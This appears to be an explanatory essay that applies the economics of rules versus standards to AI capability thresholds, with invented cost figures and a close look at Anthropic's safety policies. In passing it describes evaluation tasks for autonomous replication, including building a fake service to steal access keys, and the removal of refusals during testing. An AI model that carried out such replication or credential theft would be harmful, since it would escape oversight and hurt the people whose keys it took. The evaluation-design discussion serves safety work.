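# Rules versus Standards in the Economics of Law, Applied to AI Safety Thresholds

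## What rules, standards and AI capability thresholds are

Rules and standards are two ways of writing a command. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because its author decided in advance what counts as too fast, and a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides what "excessive" means when it judges a particular drive. Lawyers have long argued about which is better. Economists of law treat the choice largely as a question of cost. They compare the cost of working out a command's content in advance with the cost of deciding each case, and consider how often cases come up.

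The companies that build the most capable AI models also have to choose between rules and standards. Many of them have published policies for taking extra precautions when a model reaches a certain level of ability. That level can be a test score that the company fixes before the model exists. It can also be a description, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, in which case someone has to decide whether each new model fits it.

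### How a safety framework works

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current ability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its safety framework is its published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from those models. Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a simple example. If a model could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success, the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Until the developer can do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

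The "if" half of the promise is a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for further safeguards or duties. The "then" half consists of the safeguards. Some govern use, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what users ask for. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can train the refusals away. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a current example of safeguards on use. It describes one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available by application to organisations doing security or biomedical work.

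Developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it is near a threshold. Nobody can test the weapons threshold directly. In the ideal experiment, researchers would give capable amateurs some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Researchers can approximate this with laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but such studies are slow and expensive. According to the Carnegie Endowment, most evaluations in 2024 were much simpler tests, such as sets of biology questions, and were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much help in making a weapon, but one that does well may not be much help either. Some developers therefore leave a buffer by requiring safeguards once results suggest that the capability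 is close.

Someone then has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and that decision is the determination. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company publishes its reasoning every three to six months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records two thresholds that the company had changed since the previous report. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) announced in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like."

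*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered the policies of twelve developers. All twelve included safeguards on deployment and eleven included measures to protect model weights, but only nine included capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development. California and the European Union have built on this practice while leaving developers to choose their own thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their thresholds, and developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice commit to defining measurable risk tiers.

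The promise can also be looser than in the weapons example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, released in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Someone must still determine whether a threshold in such a policy has been reached, but the result may have smaller consequences.

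### The difference between a rule and a standard

Legal writers have used "rule" and "standard" in many ways. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished them only by when their content is settled. Whoever writes a rule settles its content before anyone acts under it, so only facts are left to check, whereas a standard's content is settled only when someone judges a particular case.

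*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) illustrates the difference between rules and standards with two water pollution laws. The rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. The standard bans the release of hazardous substances without listing them, and a court decides after a spill whether the substance was hazardous. Both laws may target the same chemicals, and both require somebody to find out which chemicals are dangerous, but they differ in who does that work and when.

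Rules and standards differ in degree. A legislature might list ten substances and add "and others of similar toxicity", or it might list none and state the criteria that courts should use. Each piece of advance guidance makes the law more like a rule, and few laws are purely rules or purely standards.

Capability thresholds divide in the same way. A numeric threshold is a figure on a named measure, with the method of measurement fixed in advance. A judged criterion describes the capability in words, which someone must interpret and apply to each model. A numeric threshold needs a fixed method because, as the Carnegie Endowment warns, a model that seems to lack an ability may show it after different prompting, further training or access to more tools. If the threshold is only "sixty percent on test T", an evaluator could run the test in several ways and choose among the scores.

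Most developers rely on criteria that require judgment. METR singled out xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks, and quoted Microsoft's argument that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while understanding of frontier risk is still at an early stage. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, which is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and acknowledges that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

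Kaplow thought that his analysis of legal detail also applied to private contracts and the internal organisation of firms, so the fact that most AI safety frameworks are voluntary company policies is not a great obstacle to applying it to them. Timing is a harder problem. A court usually judges past conduct, whereas a determination often comes after a model is trained but before it is released, which makes it more like the grant of a licence. Kaplow noted that in such cases a detailed and accurate decision is more valuable, because it directly controls what happens next, and that it may matter less whether the parties could learn the details beforehand. This somewhat weakens the case for rules, whose main advantage is advance guidance. Developers still need that guidance, however, because they need time to hire security staff and build safeguards, and have to plan for thresholds that their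 models have not yet reached.

### Timing and precision

Kaplow's definition separates when a command gets its content from the command's precision, his term for how detailed that content is. A rule therefore need not be cruder than a standard.

An example about airline pilots makes the separation easier to see. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), imagined a regulator who wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. The regulator could write this down in three ways:

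- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday.
- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if they fall into any of the categories in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours flown, weight, blood pressure, eyesight and other signs.

The age limit and the tables are both rules, because each sets the criteria for flying before any pilot comes up for review, but they differ greatly in precision. The age limit will ground many pilots who are fit to fly and may let some unfit pilots keep flying. The tables may sort pilots much more accurately, but they take a lot of work to apply.

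The words "unreasonable risk" make a standard, but they don't determine how precisely it is applied. An examiner could decide by glancing at the pilot's last medical report or, as Diver pointed out, by making as many separate inquiries as the tables contain. Kaplow added that people overrate the subtlety of standards because they picture a judge with unlimited time. In an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, nobody commissions many expert studies. Tax codes are rules, yet they are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked to decide an appropriate tax.

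The word "precise" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. The Federal Aviation Administration adopted the age-60 limit for pilots in 1959, and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body, called it a model of precise policy articulation, meaning that the rule was clear and simple. In Kaplow's usage, the same rule is about as imprecise as a rule can be, because it distinguishes between pilots only by a single age cutoff.

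With the two questions apart, there are four kinds of command. The thresholds in this table are invented, to show one of each.

| | Rule (content settled before anyone trains the model) | Standard (content settled when someone judges the model) |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Extra safeguards apply if the model answers more than 60 percent of a named set of biology questions correctly, under a fixed test procedure. | Extra safeguards apply if the model gives a novice significant help towards a weapon. The judge forms an overall impression from one short trial. |
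| **Complex** | Extra safeguards apply if the model matches any row of a published table, which combines scores on ten tests with the tools it can use, the people who can reach it and the form of its release. | Extra safeguards apply if the model gives a novice significant help towards a weapon. The judge weighs trials with novices, experts' reviews, the steps where help matters most and the tools within a novice's reach. |

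Both standards are worded identically, so a reader of the published framework could not tell which one the developer had adopted without knowing how its staff make their judgments.

### Why the wording does not settle the matter

Checking a threshold's text for numbers does not show whether it is a rule or a standard. Diver imagined that everyone in aviation had come to understand "unreasonable risk of accident" as "older than 60". The vague phrase would then be as clear to them as the age limit. Kaplow gave a more realistic example. If everyone knows that courts will probably rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, a ban on hazardous releases that names no substances works almost like a list. In his view, a command is a rule to the extent that the parties and the judge already share an understanding of its content, whatever its wording. A criterion for AI models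 that relies on judgment could become more rule-like in the same way. If every evaluator treated the same result in the same kind of trial as "significant help", the phrase would be as definite as a numerical threshold.

A rule with an exact figure can also end up being applied by judgment, and Anthropic's log of changes has two instances. One concerns the sixfold "scaling buffer" in the company's first policy, a safety margin in scale between the point where tests should give a warning and the threshold itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it confidently. Staff had used observation and rough estimates instead.

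The second figure appeared in a threshold of February 2026, which described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, or a doubling in the productivity of researchers, which need not speed up progress by as much. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning. By July its policy included a worked example in which the resources behind a model, counting both computing power and better algorithms, normally grow ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate of progress means roughly 81-fold growth. The revision made the threshold somewhat more like a rule, but the company must still judge whether the automation of research plausibly explains much of the doubling.

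An outsider could find out whether a framework's threshold is really a rule or a standard by adapting an experiment that Diver sketched. In it, a sample of the people who must apply a command judge the same set of hypothetical cases. The rate at which they agree with one another measures transparency, which is whether the words have a well-defined and shared meaning. The rate at which their answers match the ones the author wanted measures congruence, the fit between the command and its purpose. The time or money they spend measures accessibility, or how easy the command is to apply. Diver thought these measures expensive and imperfect, but the agreement test looks feasible for AI thresholds. One could give several teams of evaluators the same file of results and count how many reach the same determination. High agreement would suggest that the threshold works as a rule, whether or not it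 contains a number.

### What the economic analysis sets aside

Many jurists care about rules and standards for reasons other than cost. Duncan Kennedy, Frederick Schauer and Cass Sunstein have all discussed rules as a restraint on officials, who have less room for favouritism or prejudice when the answer is fixed before they know whose case it is. They also recognise that standards can be fairer, because a judge who may consider the whole situation need not punish someone the rule's author never had in mind. The economic analysis leaves most of this out. Its neglect of restraint is the greatest difficulty in applying it to AI thresholds, because a developer that judges its own model has a stake in the answer.

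Diver explained the omission by arguing that the moral values served by a well-made command can conflict. Transparency helps to secure equal treatment, accessibility lets people take part in applying the law to themselves, and congruence advances the law's purpose. A ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would be perfectly transparent but indefensible, while "immorality is prohibited" may have the right aim but gives no fair warning. A drafter can therefore argue for almost any formula by appealing to fairness. Diver proposed to put the competing values on a common scale by estimating the social costs and benefits of each formula and choosing the one with the greatest net benefit.

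## The cost model and a worked example

Diver listed four kinds of cost to count when comparing formulas by their net benefit: the effect on compliance, the cost of making the rule, the cost of applying it, and the cost of its errors. The errors are over-inclusion, which means catching cases outside the law's purpose, and under-inclusion, which means missing cases within it. Diver adapted the list loosely from Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974).

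Greater precision can raise or lower most of these costs. Clear wording helps people comply, but too many provisions make it hard to find the one that applies. A precise rule takes more research and debate to write, but it may save rulemakers from having to settle the same questions later. Even a simple rule may not have low running costs. Pilots who lose their jobs to the age-60 limit will ask for exceptions, and Diver warned that handling their petitions would take many of the same resources as judging pilots one by one.

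The list helps to predict which cost will be largest. Diver expected clear rules for offences that are easy to conceal, such as unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and for agencies with crowded dockets. He expected flexible or intricate formulas where a mistake would do great harm, as with the death penalty. The list doesn't show when one cost outweighs another, but the appendix to Kaplow's 1992 article works this out for a simplified world.

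### Who pays for information, and when

Eric Posner (not Ehrlich's co-author Richard Posner) restated the model in plain words in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997). In his version, a legislature knows how likely an act is to cause harm, but not whether it does. It can pay for research now or let a court investigate if a case comes up.

Kaplow assumes that the court would arrive at the same content as the legislature's research. The rule and the standard therefore differ in who bears the cost of determining that content and how often that cost recurs. The analysis adds up everyone's costs.

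The right-hand column of this table gives invented figures, in $ million except for the probability p. Each release of an AI model counts as one act.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| k | Extra cost of specifying a rule in advance, compared with writing a standard | 6 |
| c_r | What one actor spends to learn in advance how a rule will apply | 0.1 |
| c_s | What one actor spends to predict how a standard will apply | 0.3 |
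| c | The difference, c_s − c_r | 0.2 |
| e_r | Cost of one proceeding under a rule | 0.2 |
| e_s | Cost of one proceeding under a standard | 1.0 |
| e | The difference, e_s − e_r | 0.8 |
| p | Chance that an act leads to a proceeding | 0.5 |
| n | Number of actors, each acting once | varies |
| I | What an actor gains from knowing the content before acting | varies |

Suppose the threshold concerns how much a model helps people make biological weapons. A numeric threshold costs $6 million more to write than a judged criterion, mostly for trials with novices that show which test score corresponds to real help. Once it is set, a team can check a half-trained model against it for $0.1 million, and a formal determination costs $0.2 million. With a judged criterion, the team pays experts $0.3 million to forecast the judgment, and the formal determination costs $1 million. Half of all releases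 lead to a formal determination.

Here n is the number of acts, not disputes, and p is the chance of a proceeding. Kaplow points out that an activity can be very common even though courts rarely hear about it, because people comply, settle or escape detection.

The value I is what an actor gains by choosing with knowledge instead of guessing. For example, some companies may not know whether their waste counts as hazardous. A company with little to gain from dumping it will not dump it, even though the waste may be harmless. One with a great deal to gain will go ahead, at the risk that the waste is hazardous. Kaplow expects companies in between to pay for the information, because the answer will change what they do. An AI developer benefits from knowing early that a model will cross a threshold, because it can then build the safeguards during training. Otherwise it may have to delay releasing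 a finished product while it builds them.

An actor pays for information only if its value, I, exceeds its cost. Learning what a rule requires costs c_r, which is less than c_s, the cost of predicting a standard. If I is below c_r, nobody learns the content of either kind of command in advance. If I is between c_r and c_s, people learn what a rule requires but do not try to predict a standard. If I is above c_s, everybody learns the content in advance under either kind of command.

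### Finding the break-even point

Start with developers who never find out in advance. They behave in the same way under a rule as under a standard, because they know the content of neither, so only the costs of specification and adjudication matter. The rule costs k plus np·e_r, and the standard costs np·e_s. The rule is therefore the more expensive choice when

k > npe

In the example, a rule saves $0.5 million × 0.8 = $0.4 million in adjudication per release, so it recovers the $6 million after 15 releases. The rule and the standard have then each cost $7.5 million in total.

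If developers always find out in advance, say because knowing is worth $1 million to them, they again behave identically under both commands. They have all learned the same content, but they paid less for it under the rule. Adding the cost of learning to each side gives n·c_r + np·e_r + k for the rule and n·c_s + np·e_s for the standard, so the rule costs more when

k > nc + npe

The rule now saves $0.2 million in prediction as well as $0.4 million in adjudication on each release. The break-even point therefore falls to 10 releases, where the rule and the standard each cost $8 million.

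The algebra changes when developers find out only under a rule, because they then behave differently under the two commands. Suppose that I is $0.25 million. Developers will pay $0.1 million to learn about a rule but not $0.3 million to predict a standard. The rule gives each of them a net gain of I − c_r, or $0.15 million. It costs more than the standard when

k > n(I − c_r) + the saving in enforcement costs

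The last term is no longer simply npe because, as Posner notes, better-informed people take different precautions, which changes the number of accidents and therefore of proceedings. If p stays at 0.5, each release saves $0.55 million and the rule breaks even at about 11 releases. If informed developers face fewer proceedings and p falls to 0.4 under the rule, each release saves $0.57 million. This barely changes the result because proceedings under a rule cost so little in this example.

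Together, the three formulas give a saving per release of $0.4 million while I is below 0.1. The saving then rises by the same amount as I until it levels off at $0.6 million when I reaches 0.3. Above that point, developers would buy the information under a standard too, so the rule only makes it cheaper. If the cost figures are right, the break-even point is between 10 and 15 releases for any value of I.

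Real populations are mixed, as Posner also notes. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules on which routes lorries may take with hazardous cargo. Most drivers never carry such cargo and ignore the rules, while those who carry it regularly learn them. The total saving for a mixed population is the sum of each group's savings. If twelve releases divide equally among developers who never learn, developers who always learn and developers who learn only a rule, the savings are 1.6 + 2.4 + 2.2 = $6.2 million, so the rule is better by $0.2 million.

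### What happens if the first decision sets a precedent

In the model so far, every proceeding under a standard starts from scratch. In practice, later adjudicators may follow an earlier ruling, and Kaplow treats such a precedent as turning the standard, at least partly, into a rule. Later proceedings then cost e_r instead of e_s. The precedent's other savings depend on how many people have already acted.

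Suppose first that all the releases happen before anyone decides a case. The precedent comes too late to guide any developer, but it makes the remaining proceedings cheaper. As long as at least one case arises, the standard's extra adjudication cost is e, paid once, instead of npe. If nobody learns in advance, the rule costs more whenever k > e, which is true in the example for any number of releases. If everybody learns in advance, the condition becomes k > nc + e, and the break-even point rises from 10 releases to 26. If developers learn only under a rule, the condition is k > n(I − c_r) + e, and the break-even point rises from about 11 releases to about 35.

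Precedent makes a greater difference if releases come one at a time. Only the developers up to and including the first one to face a proceeding then have to manage without guidance. With p at 0.5 that is two releases on average, or 1/p. The standard's extra cost therefore stops growing:

- If nobody learns in advance, it is at most e, or $0.8 million.
- If everybody does, it is at most c/p + e, or $1.2 million.
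- If developers learn only under a rule, it is at most (I − c_r)/p + e, or $1.1 million.

None of these comes near the $6 million that a rule would cost to specify, so the standard is cheaper however many releases follow.

| When developers learn the content in advance | Break-even without precedent | With precedent, all releases before the first decision | With precedent, releases one at a time |
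|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 | none: the standard is always cheaper | none: the standard is always cheaper |
| Under a rule or a standard | 10 | 26 | none: the standard is always cheaper |
| Under a rule only | about 11 | about 35 | none: the standard is always cheaper |

This apparently decisive case for standards depends on the generous assumption that an ordinary proceeding, costing $1 million, will produce content that would have cost an extra $6 million to work out in advance. Kaplow observes that most of the cost of formulating a rule must eventually be paid anyway, when the adjudicator establishes the precedent.

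Suppose the first adjudicator must do all the work the rule's author would have done, and spends $6.2 million instead of $1 million. If developers never learn in advance, the rule and the standard now cost the same once a proceeding takes place. If they do learn in advance, the rule is cheaper by $0.4 million. If they learn only under a rule, it is cheaper by $0.3 million, because two releases on average have gone ahead without the rule's guidance. Over a long series of releases, precedent favours the standard only if the extra cost of the first decision, compared with an ordinary one, is less than about $5 million.

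A standard can still save money by putting off work that may turn out to be unnecessary. With only three releases, there is a one-in-eight chance that no proceeding ever takes place and nobody pays to work out the law's content. Waiting may also bring better information. Kaplow doubts that it usually does, because adjudicators often announce precedents knowing little more than was known at the start, and each case supplies only one data point. A lawmaker who needs more information may get it sooner from a study.

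The same doubt applies to AI. Suppose evaluators decide that a model that scored 40 percent on a set of biology questions gives novices no significant help. That decision is useful for later models that score 35 percent, but it does little to settle where between 40 and 100 percent the line should fall, which the developer will need to know when a stronger model arrives. A first decision that takes little effort may therefore replace only a small part of the rule.

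### Decisions made before release

The cost model needs some adjustment because a safety determination, like a licence, usually comes before release. In his later encyclopedia entry, Kaplow says that for licences and other decisions about future conduct, the distinction between specifying a law's content before the act and specifying it afterwards "may be moot", because a definitive answer comes before the conduct either way. He adds that rules keep one advantage, since deciding a question once for a whole class of cases may still be cheaper than deciding it again for each applicant.

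A pure licensing system removes the terms for learning in advance from the algebra and leaves only adjudication. It also raises p, because every applicant for a licence gets a decision, whereas a factory that pollutes may never end up in court. If every release gets a determination, p is 1 and a rule costs more than a standard when k > ne. The break-even point in the example is then 7.5 releases, half of what it was when only half of the releases led to a proceeding. Licensing weakens the case for advance guidance, but with these figures the increase in adjudication matters more.

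Kaplow also says that the original analysis still applies to the extent that the decision influences what people do beforehand. The decision has that influence here because developers have to prepare safeguards in advance. Thieves can also steal a model's weights before its release, so some of the harm a threshold is meant to prevent can occur before the formal decision. With p at 1 and the learning terms restored, the break-even point is about 6.3 releases if I is $0.25 million and 6 if I is $1 million.

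Diver found that policymakers tend to write vaguer standards for licences than for prohibitions. He thought this reasonable because a licence requires a prediction about future conduct, often about something large and complicated, such as the effect of a new competitor on a market. Sometimes the official also has to pick the best of several applicants. He expected clear rules mainly where officials make many small decisions, as with driving licences.

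Releasing a frontier AI model is more like chartering a bank than licensing a driver, so Diver gives some support for judged criteria. But his main reason is that simple rules misclassify complicated cases, and Kaplow's assumption of identical content excludes the cost of those errors. That cost can be added to the total. If a numeric threshold's errors cost $0.8 million more per release than those of case-by-case judgment, they would cancel the whole saving in adjudication, and in a pure licensing system the rule would never pay for itself.

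### Few developers, each with its own threshold

Most law applies to thousands or millions of people, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. The inequalities still apply when n is small, but the result depends heavily on whether the companies share a threshold. Suppose five developers will each release four models while a threshold remains in use, and every release gets a determination. Four determinations are fewer than the break-even point of 7.5, so each developer on its own should use a judged criterion. If all five wrote their own numeric thresholds, they would spend $30 million on specification to save $16 million on adjudication. A single shared numeric threshold would cost $6 million and save the same $16 million.

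Diver notes that a rule becomes more expensive to write as more people with more divergent values have to agree on it, so he expects legislatures and commissions to favour open-ended formulas. In this example, though, the five developers could spend up to $10 million on reaching agreement before sharing a number stopped being worthwhile.

A developer that writes its own threshold fills several roles that Kaplow kept separate. It pays for specifying the threshold, its staff forecast whether the next model will cross it, and it then makes the determination. Much of the forecasting work may carry over to the determination. If a team has already spent $0.3 million on expert reviews, the formal assessment may need only another $0.7 million. Adding both costs in full would count the reviews twice. If all the forecasting work carries over under both kinds of threshold, c drops out and the break-even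 point returns to 7.5 releases.

Staff may also find a vague criterion easier to use than outsiders would. Diver thought that an agency's instructions to its own enforcement officers did not need to be as clear as its rules for the public, because the officers have similar training and work under closer supervision. A developer's evaluators are in much the same position, so a judged criterion may be easy to predict inside the company. An outside reviewer or a rival who wants to adopt the criterion lacks that advantage.

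### When the developer's gain differs from society's

The upper limit on the rule's advantage depends on the assumption that private actors have the right incentive to acquire information. Kaplow explains that they do if they are strictly liable for the harm they cause and adjudicators make no predictable errors, because they then bear all the costs of their activities and information is worth as much to them as to society. A company that contributed to a pandemic could not pay for the damage, so it will value a warning less than society does.

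Suppose that early knowledge is worth $0.25 million to a developer but $2 million to society. The developer will spend $0.1 million to learn about a rule but will not spend $0.3 million to predict a standard. Under a rule, society gains $1.9 million per release from the developer's better preparation. If every release requires a determination, society also saves $0.8 million per release on adjudication. The rule now pays for itself by the third release. A standard would do almost as well if the developer had to pay for the forecast, so a duty to assess models early could weaken the case for a numerical threshold.

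Information that helps a company get round a law benefits only that company, so Kaplow acknowledges that private spending on information may be too high as well as too low.

It is harder to assume that whoever applies the standard would give it the same content as the rule, because the inequalities contain no term for a developer's stake in the answer.

### Can anyone estimate the inputs?

Posner accepted the logic of the model but doubted that anyone could use it. A legislature can save effort by leaving work to the courts. It can also save effort in deciding whether to do so, by guessing the costs instead of commissioning studies. But then it has to decide whether a guess is good enough, which may require another study, and so on without end.

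He also argued that if the legislature's studies are broad enough to supply every number in the model, they will reveal the best content for the law, and the legislature might as well enact a rule. If the studies are narrower, the regress returns. Relying on what legislators already know does not obviously help. Posner asked why they would know enough to choose between a rule and a standard but not enough to write the rule.

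Several of the inputs are fairly simple to estimate. A laboratory can quote a price for a trial with novices without knowing how the trial will turn out, and a developer can look up what its last determination cost and count the releases it has planned. Nobody can tell from these figures which test score corresponds to real help with a weapon. The dilemma is harder to resolve for I, the value of early knowledge, because estimating it requires some idea of the harm and of how far precautions would reduce that harm, which is much of what the rule's author would have to find out.

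The worked example also suggests that the regress can stop once a rough estimate shows either that one option is far cheaper or that the two are close enough for a mistake to cost little. With the original figures, the standard is cheaper below 10 releases and the rule is cheaper above 15, whatever I is, so a developer expecting four releases or forty does not need to estimate I. At 12 releases the answer does depend on I, but a wrong choice costs at most $1.2 million, so estimating I is not worth more than that. This reply is weaker if society values early knowledge much more than developers do, because the saving per release is then no longer capped in the same way.

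Posner also objected on empirical grounds that courts and legislatures do not seem to carry out these calculations, or even to behave as if they did. Legislatures mostly copy older laws. Courts derive a rule when earlier cases on a recurring set of facts use similar reasoning and reach similar results, and fall back on a standard when the cases are few or inconsistent.

The courts' habit is closer to the model than he acknowledges. Recurrent facts mean n is high, and consistent earlier decisions mean k is low because most of the reasoning has already been done. In any case, the inequalities are advice about what to choose, which could be good even if lawmakers have ignored it.

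A developer that wants to follow the advice should estimate k most carefully, because the break-even point is proportional to it. If specifying the threshold cost $12 million instead of $6 million, the break-even points would rise from 15, 10 and about 11 releases to 30, 20 and about 22.

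## The cost of fixing a number in advance

The specification cost k pays for several pieces of work. Before a developer can write a numeric threshold, it needs:

- a route to harm, meaning an account of who would cause the harm, how they would do it, and which step the model would make easier
- a measure that tracks the model's ability to help with that step, such as a set of tasks
- a cut-off, the score at which the added risk calls for more safeguards
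- a protocol for drawing out the model's full ability, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless
- a margin for progress, so that the test gives a warning before the model becomes dangerous, even if the model improves between tests

A judged criterion also needs at least an outline of a route to harm, but the developer can work out the rest once it has a model to examine. Anthropic, a well-documented case, fixed a set of numbers in September 2023, reviewed its compliance a year later, and has rewritten its thresholds several times since.

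### The numbers in the 2023 policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The company placed its models at the second level. A model that crossed either of two thresholds would need the safeguards of the third level.

The threshold for misuse depended on a judgment about whether access to the model would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. The threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire resources and keep itself running without human help, was numeric. A model would cross it by passing at least half of a set of tasks.

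Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders. In one, the model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that would steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to add an administration page to a common web-programming tool. The company set numbers for almost every part of the test and its timing.

| Figure | What it governed | Anthropic's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 hours | Time a human expert would need for each task | The tasks should be simpler steps towards full replication |
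| 1 success in 10 tries | Passing a task | Developers can probably improve a model that succeeds a tenth of the time |
| 50 percent of tasks | Crossing the threshold | A conservative figure builds in a safety margin |
| About $1,000 | Computing budget for each attempt | An expert's eight hours would cost about the same |
| Under 1 percent of training cost | Later improvements that count as part of the model's ability | A thief could cheaply retrain a stolen model |
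| Fourfold growth in effective compute, or 3 months | Longest gap between tests | Both larger training runs and better techniques make models more capable |
| Sixfold growth in effective compute | Margin between the warning and the danger | It exceeds the fourfold gap, so training can continue during testing |

Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training, adjusted upwards for better methods.

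At the basic budget, five tasks with ten attempts each would cost at most about $50,000 in computing. Staff would also have to prepare the model and read its attempts, but a frontier developer can easily afford the test. Finding out whether the figures are right is much harder than running it.

### What makes each piece costly

For misuse, Anthropic planned to start by asking which actors might attempt which kinds of attack, against what targets, how likely they were to try and how bad the result would be. It would then define the abilities that would raise that risk unacceptably, and finally look for measurable signs of them. The company began with biology and planned a written report and a series of workshops with leading biosecurity experts. It warned of "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the work. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic was still "uncertain how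 to choose a specific threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic set a number for the replication threshold sooner, but later changed its mind about the route to harm. In October 2024 it concluded that the replication abilities it first considered did not require the third level of safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. A developer can therefore write an exact number with less initial work by putting off the hardest part of the research, but may have to replace the number once that research is done.

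The measure has to track harm as well as ability. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objected that passing half the tasks was "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk". It suggested stating thresholds as absolute risk above a baseline, for example a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. That figure is closer to what the public cares about, but no test measures it directly, and there is no record of such catastrophes to check an estimate against. Without an agreed method of estimation, the threshold would still be a judged criterion, because someone would have to decide which test results correspond to that level of risk.

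A measure also has to be maintained, and each round of maintenance repeats some of the specification cost. Anthropic planned to replace any task that turned up in a model's training data, since the model might have memorised the solution, and to rewrite task descriptions that a human expert could reasonably misunderstand. Each new task would have to be about as hard as the one it replaced, which the company intended to check by testing people on the tasks.

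To derive the cut-off from the risk, a developer would need to know how much more harm a model that passes three of the five tasks could do than one that passes two. The answer may also depend on the safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic declined to set a pass mark for the exercises in which experts try to get round its safeguards, saying that a principled mark would depend on how well it could monitor use and how quickly it could respond to a successful attack. A score that is acceptable for a closely monitored service may be too high for one with little monitoring.

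The protocol can matter as much as the cut-off. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt at any of the five tasks. With ten tries at each task, it has a 40 percent chance of passing any given task and about a 32 percent chance of passing three or more. With twenty tries, the same model's chance of passing three or more rises to about 75 percent.

Some parts of the protocol are hard to express as a number. Anthropic wanted evaluators to use the best techniques known at the time, including further training, better prompts and software that lets the model use tools. Evaluators also had to remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and to read its failed attempts in case the testing software was at fault. "The best techniques known at the time" is a standard, and the numeric threshold depended on it. Anthropic could hardly have avoided this,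 because tests limited to a fixed list of techniques would soon have understated what a skilled attacker could do.

The margin depends on a forecast. Suppose the test gives its warning at 100 units of effective compute and the model becomes dangerous at 600. A model at 99 units, just below the warning level, could grow to 396 before its next test, still well short of 600. But to confirm that the margin is sixfold, the company would have to know both points, and nobody has built a model at the second. The margin may also last less time than it seems. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, developers would use up a sixfold margin in about six months.

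### What the company found after a year

Anthropic reported in an October 2024 compliance review that it had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline. Staff had used the time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and the company extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks with tests that it considered a better measure of two to eight hours of expert work, although on one reading the policy required a formal amendment first. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the company could not establish the sixfold buffer with its methods. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

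Not all of these cases count against fixing a number in advance. The three-month deadline took almost no effort to specify, and anyone could check it. Strictly applied, it would have penalised a short delay that improved the tests, which is a mild case of over-inclusion. The missing techniques were potentially more serious, because they could have made the model look weaker than it was, but there the company had fallen short of a standard. The replaced tasks are better evidence of the drawbacks of a fixed measure, since staff had found tasks they thought better and the text was an obstacle to using them. The company set a number for the buffer before it had any way to measure it.

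The review also shows that definite commitments make lapses easier to identify. Anthropic could report a three-day delay because it had promised to test every three months. The same delay would not have broken a promise to test regularly. The company concluded that it needed both more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance.

### From test scores to descriptions

The policy that took effect that month dropped the prespecified tests. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the policy's change log, prespecified tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. General requirements replaced the 1 percent figure and the sixfold buffer. Evaluators had to match the effort that realistic attackers would make and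 estimate informally how much models would improve before the next round of tests.

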